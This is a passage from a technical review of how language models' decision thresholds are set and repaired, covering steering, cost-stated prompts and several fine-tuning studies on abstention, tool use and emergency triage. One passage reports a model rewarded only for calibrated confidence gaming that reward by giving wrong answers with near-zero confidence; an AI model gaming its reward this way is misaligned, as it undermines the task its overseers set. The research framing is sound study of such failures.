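An answer-word bias moves the cut-off on the logit margin and doesn't require access to the hidden state. It did at least as well as steering in 19 of the 20 combinations where both were possible. Only steering could work on the fifth test, because the replies were free-form and had no fixed answer word. Steering raised accuracy there by almost five points for Mistral-24B and phi-4.

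The 50 examples were used to bring the criterion close to zero. A hospital that considers missed emergencies much worse than needless referrals would instead have to choose the strength or bias that results in the least total harm from these two errors on its labelled cases.

### Matching the repair to the fault

If a model ranks cases well and its decision takes the form of a probability or a fixed answer, the most dependable repair is an external cut-off or an answer-word bias. The developer can see the threshold, test it on labelled cases and change it without affecting anything else. When the consequences of a mistake vary from case to case, as with large and small card payments, the developer should correct the probabilities rather than fit one cut-off. By day, the clinic's program would convert a stated 20% to 4% and a stated 40% to 20%, and could then apply the cost rule using the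 consequences of each kind of mistake for that patient.

Stating the costs in the prompt suits work that is hard to reduce to one probability, such as a long task in which an agent keeps meeting new kinds of risk. It works best with a model that can reason before answering, and the developer still has to measure the model's decisions. A prompt that works for one model may not suit its replacement. Kumaran and colleagues found that, given the same invitation to abstain, GPT-4o abstained below about 77% confidence and Gemma 3 27B only below about 39%. Worked examples in a prompt can recentre a model's answers, and system prompts can shift how readily it refuses, but neither specifies a cost ratio.

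Steering is mainly useful for open models that act through free-form replies, where there is no answer word to adjust. Its strength doesn't correspond to a probability or to how bad each kind of error is, so the only way to find the threshold it produces is to test the model on labelled cases. None of these repairs will help much if the model ranks cases badly.

Every repair requires someone to weight each error by how bad it is. *UtilityBench* (2026) notes that these weights depend on how people value the consequences, which no accuracy test can determine. The model is a poor source because the weights it reports often do not match its decisions. Its developer usually does not know how full a particular hospital is or how many reviewers a platform employs. The organisation that uses the model should therefore set the weights with the people who would suffer from the errors, and revise them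 when conditions change. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume that the harm of an error and the value of a person's time are known and fixed, but point out that both may be uncertain in practice.

People do not always have to agree on an exact ratio. By day, the clinic in the example should use the 30% cut-off if a missed emergency is from 4 to 24 times as bad as a needless referral, so someone who favours a ratio of 5 and someone who favours 20 would refer the same patients. At night, whether to refer the 20% group depends on whether the ratio is above 6, so these two people would have to settle their disagreement before the clinic could set the cut-off.

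## What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects remain without a special prompt or an external program. It can change how probable the model thinks a problem is in a given case, the threshold at which the model acts, or the rule it uses to set that threshold based on how bad each kind of mistake would be. These changes can produce the same behaviour on familiar cases.

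Suppose a clinic's model estimates a patient's chance of an emergency at 20% and advises waiting, although a missed emergency is ten times as bad as a needless referral. After fine-tuning, the model refers this patient. It might now estimate the chance at 60%, or it might still estimate 20% but refer everyone above 9%. It might also have learned to calculate the 9% threshold from how bad each error is, as stated in the prompt. If the clinic later decides that the two errors are equally bad, this patient should wait, but only a model that learned to calculate the threshold will change its advice when the prompt is updated.

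### Teaching the cost calculation

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B to do a short calculation before deciding whether to hand a prediction to a person. The calculation in each training answer converts the accuracy figure in the prompt to an error rate, then multiplies it by how many times worse a mistake is than a handover. If the product exceeds 1, the answer is to hand over. For example, if accuracy is 91% and a mistake is 8 times worse than a handover, the product is 9% × 8 = 0.72, so the model should act alone. If a mistake is 20 times worse, the product is 1.8 and the model should hand over.

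The training cases covered hotel bookings, loans and toxic comments, with mistakes 2 to 50 times as costly as a handover. The researchers tested the model on these subjects and on film ratings, which it had not been trained on, and worded the costs in three ways. The model made the right decision every time in 11 of the 12 combinations of subject and wording, including all three for films. In the twelfth it was right 98.3% of the time, which the researchers attribute to a case where acting and handing over cost the same.

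The film test changed the subject, but the prompt still stated an accuracy figure in the same way. Removing that figure lowered the share of correct decisions to about 84% on both hotel bookings and loans. The model's arithmetic was still right, but it made up the accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%.

The 84% overstates what the model learned. Training taught it the rule but not how to estimate its own accuracy. If it assumes an accuracy of 80% for every case, it will act alone when a mistake is 2 or 4 times as bad as a handover, and hand over when a mistake is at least 8 times as bad, regardless of the case. This is usually right when the ratio is very low or very high. At a ratio of 4, where the threshold is 75% and the accuracy of the individual prediction matters most, the model was right only 48% to 68% of the time.

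### Training on the model's own beliefs

In most tasks nobody supplies the probability, so the model has to estimate one and then act on it. Yamin and colleagues fine-tuned the six small models that had so often contradicted their own stated probabilities. They took the probability each model gave when the prompt mentioned no decision, worked out the best action from that probability and the costs, and trained the model to give both the probability and the action.

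For example, if a model put a student's risk of dropping out at 30%, and missing a dropout was ten times as bad as giving needless support, the target answer was 30% and an offer of support. If needless support was ten times as bad as missing a dropout, the target answer was 30% and no support. The targets never included whether the student dropped out, so the training could make a model more consistent but was not designed to make it more accurate.

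One version of each model answered immediately, and another wrote out the calculation first. To test what carried over to new cases, the researchers kept five of the 20 subjects out of training, along with two of the eight framings at a time. In the easier test, training included a framing closely related to the new one. For example, a model trained without bets was still trained on trades, which have the same structure. In the harder test, the related framing was left out of training too.

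After training, writing out the calculation usually gave the most consistent decisions. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves less than 2% of the time on familiar framings, compared with 5% to 8% before training with a step-by-step prompt. But when both related framings were new, the two Qwen models and the middle-sized Gemma model did worse than they had with that prompt before training.

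The versions that answered immediately also improved, but they still contradicted themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions when both related framings were new. By contrast, the error rate on new subjects was within three percentage points of the rate on familiar ones for five of the six models, and lower for the sixth.

The stability of the stated probabilities followed the opposite pattern. Before training, mentioning costs moved the immediate answers by 0.16 to 0.24 more than random variation would. Training reduced this to between 0.02 and 0.12. New framings added at most 0.02, but new subjects made the shift two to three times as large. A hospital that rewords its costs should therefore recheck whether the model still applies them correctly. If it starts using the model for a new kind of patient, it should recheck whether mentioning costs moves the probabilities.

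### Noticing that a cost is missing

A model that has learned the rule also needs to detect when the prompt leaves out a cost. Yamin and colleagues trained other versions of the six models on their test for missing costs, which omits one or both costs in half of its cases.

The versions that answered immediately gave the right diagnosis most often, in 85% of cases for the smallest Gemma model and in 93% to 99.7% for the other five. Before training, no model had exceeded 43% when answering immediately, or 87% with any prompt. But when both costs were present, 12% to 27% of these versions' decisions still contradicted their own probabilities. Asking one model for the diagnosis and the decision in the same reply seems to make the decision worse.

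The researchers therefore combined two fine-tuned models. The first checks whether the case includes both costs. If it finds that a cost is missing, it names the cost, reports a probability and stops. If it finds both, it passes the case to the model that writes out the calculation, which makes its own probability estimate and decides.

This routed system got both the diagnosis and any required decision right in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 78% to 94% for the immediate-answer model alone. It was the best arrangement for five of the six models and within two points of the best for the sixth. The gate was the same model in both arrangements, so the whole gain came from better decisions on complete cases. A decision counted as right if it fit the model's own probability, even if that probability was wrong.

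Users rarely state the costs, so a gate like this would stop almost every chatbot conversation unless the organisation running the chatbot put its costs in the system prompt.

### Moving the threshold alone

Fine-tuning can also move a threshold without teaching a model any rule or showing it any correct answers. Dong and colleagues had already used activation steering to make models readier to act. They then trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, a method called distillation. The steered copy is the teacher, and the student starts with the same weights but no steering. For 940 questions from the FlipAct test, training reduces the loss

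L = Σ_q Σ_w p_T(w | q) × ln [ p_T(w | q) / p_S(w | q) ]

where p_T and p_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to the word w as the answer to question q. The sum over words is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two agree completely. If the teacher answers Yes with a probability of 60% and the student with 30%, and all other answers are No, the divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.7), or about 0.19. The student reduces it by moving towards 60%, whether or not Yes is correct.

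A student can learn a new threshold this way without getting better or worse at telling cases apart. Suppose its logit margin for Yes is −1 when a tool would help and −3 when the same tool would do harm, so the student answers No in both cases. If the teacher's margins are +1 and −1, the student learns to answer Yes when the tool would help, but the gap between its margins is still 2.

These are the results on 940 other questions, averaged over three training runs. The crossing point is the evidence score at which the fitted curve reaches 50% Yes answers, and the slope measures discrimination:

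| | Crossing point before | After | Slope before | After | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 60% | 64% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.88 | +0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 65% | 70% |
| gemma-3-12b | +2.17 | +0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 59% | 61% |
| Mistral-24B | +3.47 | +0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 59% | 62% |

All four models became readier to act, although the shift for gemma-3-12b fell just short of the researchers' standard for significance. Qwen3-8B went from too reluctant to too ready. None of the slopes changed significantly, but the estimates for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-24B were too imprecise to rule out a moderate change. Fine-tuning the models to imitate a copy steered in a random direction moved the crossing points at most a fifth as far.

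The shift carried over to six other tests, which covered tool use, missing information and planning. The criterion moved towards acting in all 23 combinations of model and test that the researchers could score. The AUC, which they could measure on five of the tests, never changed by more than about 0.01.

This raised balanced accuracy by one to six percentage points in all ten combinations where the model had been too reluctant to act. It lowered balanced accuracy in 12 of the 13 where the model had been too ready, though often only slightly. The largest fall was almost ten points, for Mistral-24B on When2Tool. That model already called a tool in nearly every case that needed one, so making it readier to call could add little except needless calls.

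### How much of the shift is a preference for "Yes"

On FlipAct, a student could also imitate its teacher by learning to prefer the word "Yes". Dong and colleagues checked this with their reversed questions, where "No" means acting. After distillation, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often on the original questions and 11 points less often on the reversed ones. Half the difference between these changes, about 20 points, reflects a stronger preference for "Yes". Their average, about 9 points, reflects a greater readiness to act. Readiness also rose by 9 points in Mistral-24B but hardly changed in the other two models.

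The researchers then trained Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b to imitate a copy whose only change was a higher score for "Yes". On the four outside tests with yes-or-no answers, this training moved the criterion at least as far as imitating the steered copy did. On the two tests with other kinds of answer, imitating the steered copy moved the criterion further in every run, so imitating the steered copy changed more than the preference for the word "Yes".

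These extra effects were small, though. On When2Call, where the model chooses between four replies, distillation shifted the criterion by 0.04 to 0.07 across the four models, which changes the share of tool calls by about two or three percentage points. The method is therefore likely to help much less than the FlipAct results suggest when an agent does not answer yes or no.

Training Qwen3-8B just to prefer "Yes" also made it readier to act on the two tests that didn't use yes-or-no answers. The effect was about half to three quarters as large as that of training it to imitate the steered copy. Fine-tuning on yes-or-no questions for an unrelated purpose might therefore change how readily an agent acts. Dong and colleagues suggest that preference training could have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

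### Training on correct answers

When Dong and colleagues instead trained the same four models on the correct answers to 1,203 questions, accuracy on new FlipAct questions rose by 17 to 24 percentage points. The slopes rose by about 0.5 to 1.2 and the crossing points ended within about 0.4 of zero, so this training improved both the judgement and the threshold.

The better judgement did not carry over to the six outside tests. Discrimination rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by about as much. Similarly, Laubrock's 2,000 labelled texts improved the recognition of AI writing in news and textbooks but not in chats.

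Labels can also train a separate judge that decides which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3-14B answer factual questions and trained a copy of the model to predict whether each answer was right. A program then showed an answer only if its predicted probability of being right exceeded a threshold of 65% or 85%. The table compares this trained judge with the original model's ratings of its own answers, after calibration on trivia questions. The last two columns combine the two thresholds:

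| | AUC | Questions answered | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trivia questions (TriviaQA)** | | | |
| Original model's ratings | 0.78 | 20% | 23% |
| Trained judge | 0.85 | 31% | 15% |
| **Questions from another dataset (NQ-Open)** | | | |
| Original model's ratings | 0.65 | 11% | 64% |
| Trained judge | 0.79 | 10% | 43% |

The researchers also used the training labels to fit a simple correction that could only rescale the original ratings. This correction gave no improvement, so the gain came from ranking the answers better, not from calibrating the ratings.

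The better ranking carried over to the second dataset, but the calibration did not. The 43% error rate is far above the 35% and 15% that the two thresholds should allow, and never answering would have scored slightly higher. The grading accepted only exact matches to a list of answers, which makes this result look worse than it is. A person who reviewed 150 of the replies found that 40 marked wrong were right.

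Other training rewards a model directly for stating accurate probabilities. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports that when a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model was rewarded for both correctness and accurate confidence, its calibration error fell from 0.53 to 0.06, but its AUC rose only from 0.63 to 0.67.

Average confidence, inferred from the published figures, fell only slightly, from about 84% before training to 79% after. Accuracy rose from 31% to 72%, so calibration improved mainly because more answers were correct. When the model was rewarded only for accurate confidence, it was right less than 1% of the time but had almost perfect calibration. It could earn the reward by giving wrong answers with almost no confidence.

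### Penalties weighted for safety

Developers can also make the reward reflect how serious each kind of error is. In *Performance and safety of a fine-tuned small language model*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model for a Korean children's emergency department to assign each child one of five levels, with level 1 the most urgent. They rewarded it most for agreeing with the triage nurse, penalised under-triage more than over-triage, and added a further penalty for rating a level 1 or 2 child as level 4 or 5.

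They compared the result with XGBoost, a conventional classifier that used only structured data such as vital signs, on 14,832 visits:

| | XGBoost | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.4% | 58.6% |
| Under-triage | 16.1% | 14.8% |
| Over-triage | 14.5% | 26.6% |
| Level 1 or 2 rated as level 4 or 5 | 8.6% | 5.8% |
| Level 1 recognised as level 1 | 52.2% | 38.2% |

The language model made fewer of the errors that carried the extra penalty, but over-triaged far more often. At the boundary between levels 3 and 4, where a rating of 1, 2 or 3 counts as escalation, the language model had a d′ (discrimination) of 1.4 and a criterion (threshold) of −0.4, while XGBoost had a d′ of 1.8 and a criterion of about zero. The language model caught 86% of the more urgent children at a false-alarm rate of 37%. XGBoost could have caught about 93% at the same false-alarm rate if its threshold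 had been lowered.

The study does not show that the weighted penalties caused the over-triage, because Lee and colleagues did not train a version with equal penalties. Before fine-tuning, the model already placed most children at levels 2 and 3, so it may have over-triaged more than it did afterwards.

The penalties also did little for the sickest children. Of the 251 at level 1, the model rated only four as level 4 and none as level 5, but it placed most of the others at level 2 or 3, where the extra penalty did not apply. A heavy penalty for crossing several boundaries may have little effect on the boundary between levels 1 and 2. Level 1 cases were also rare, at 1.7% of visits, so the model had few examples to learn from.

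In a second run, the researchers balanced the five levels more evenly in the training data and trained for twice as long. Accuracy fell to 36%, and the model recognised only 28% of level 4 children, down from 60%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the rebalanced data and the heavier penalty for under-triage together pushed the ratings towards urgency. Both lower the threshold for calling a case urgent, so using both may correct for the same problem twice. The longer training could also have contributed, because the same run changed both the data balance and the training time.

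### When the costs change after training

Training with a fixed penalty for wrong answers can fail to teach the right threshold even when the penalty matches the harm a wrong answer does. In Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics task, the model needed 75% accuracy for answering to score better than abstaining at the lower of two penalties. It passed that level within 40 training steps and kept answering. At the higher penalty it needed 90% but reached only 77% to 80%, and it stopped answering between steps 40 and 80. The model was learning to solve problems and to abstain at the same time, and its final threshold depended on which it learned faster.

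If the harm from a wrong answer changes later, an organisation can switch to a model trained with a different penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues used their family of models in sequence, starting with the most cautious and taking the first answer that any of them gave. On competition mathematics, the four models trained with penalties from 10 down to 1 together got 88.5% of problems right and 6.9% wrong, and left 4.6% unanswered. Adding the model trained without a penalty brought the results to 90.0% right and 10.0% wrong. Adding it is worthwhile only if the loss from a wrong answer is less than about half the gain from a right one.

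A single model that follows whatever threshold the prompt states would be more convenient, but it is difficult to train. Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold. After training at two thresholds, the model did not follow others consistently, and adding one line to the prompt made it stop abstaining. A version trained at four thresholds answered less often as the threshold rose, but it still often broke the rule that its training examples followed.

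Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, stating thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% in the training prompts and setting the penalty for errors to match. When they raised the threshold from 65% to 85% on new questions, the share of questions answered fell by only 2.0 percentage points. It fell by 2.2 points in a control model whose reward had always used 75%, so matching the reward to the prompt had no detectable effect. With the trained judge and an external program, the same change reduced the share from about 41% to 21%.

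*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* explains why an earlier method by Wu and colleagues also produced a model that ignored the stated threshold. The usual training algorithm, GRPO, samples a group of replies to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each reply's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If half of the replies are right and half are wrong, their rewards are 1 and −1 at a threshold of 50%, and 1 and −9 at 90%. After this step, both pairs become 1 and −1, so the heavier penalty has no effect. The size of the penalty can matter only when a group contains right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which was rare.

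The remedy, called RLEC, leaves out the division. Large penalties would then dominate training, so RLEC multiplies every reward at threshold t by (1 − t)^b, where b rises from 0 to 1 during training. This factor doesn't affect whether answering is worthwhile, because it equally scales all rewards at a given threshold.

After training with RLEC, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model did respond to the threshold. As the threshold rose from 10% to 90%, the share of questions it abstained on rose from 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%. On competition mathematics, a model trained this way kept adjusting at thresholds up to 95%, although it had been trained only on thresholds up to 90%.

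These experiments may also explain Terven and colleagues' result. Their training already left out the division, but their rewards were the same as RLEC's with b fixed at 1. When the RLEC researchers kept b at 1 throughout, their model also failed to distinguish the thresholds. Terven and colleagues used only 504 training questions for each model, compared with 30,000 for RLEC, so their models may also have had too little training.

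A model that responds to a threshold can still apply it to bad estimates. On SimpleQA-Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, the smaller RLEC model's accuracy averaged 38 percentage points below the stated threshold, although the thresholds averaged only 45%. The shortfall was 39 points for a model trained only to answer correctly.

The researchers also compared RLEC with a model trained to state its confidence, combined with a program that applied the threshold. They used a score that pools all eight tests and weights errors by the stated threshold. The combination did slightly better with 4-billion-parameter models (0.235 against 0.214), but RLEC did slightly better with 30-billion-parameter models (0.261 against 0.236).
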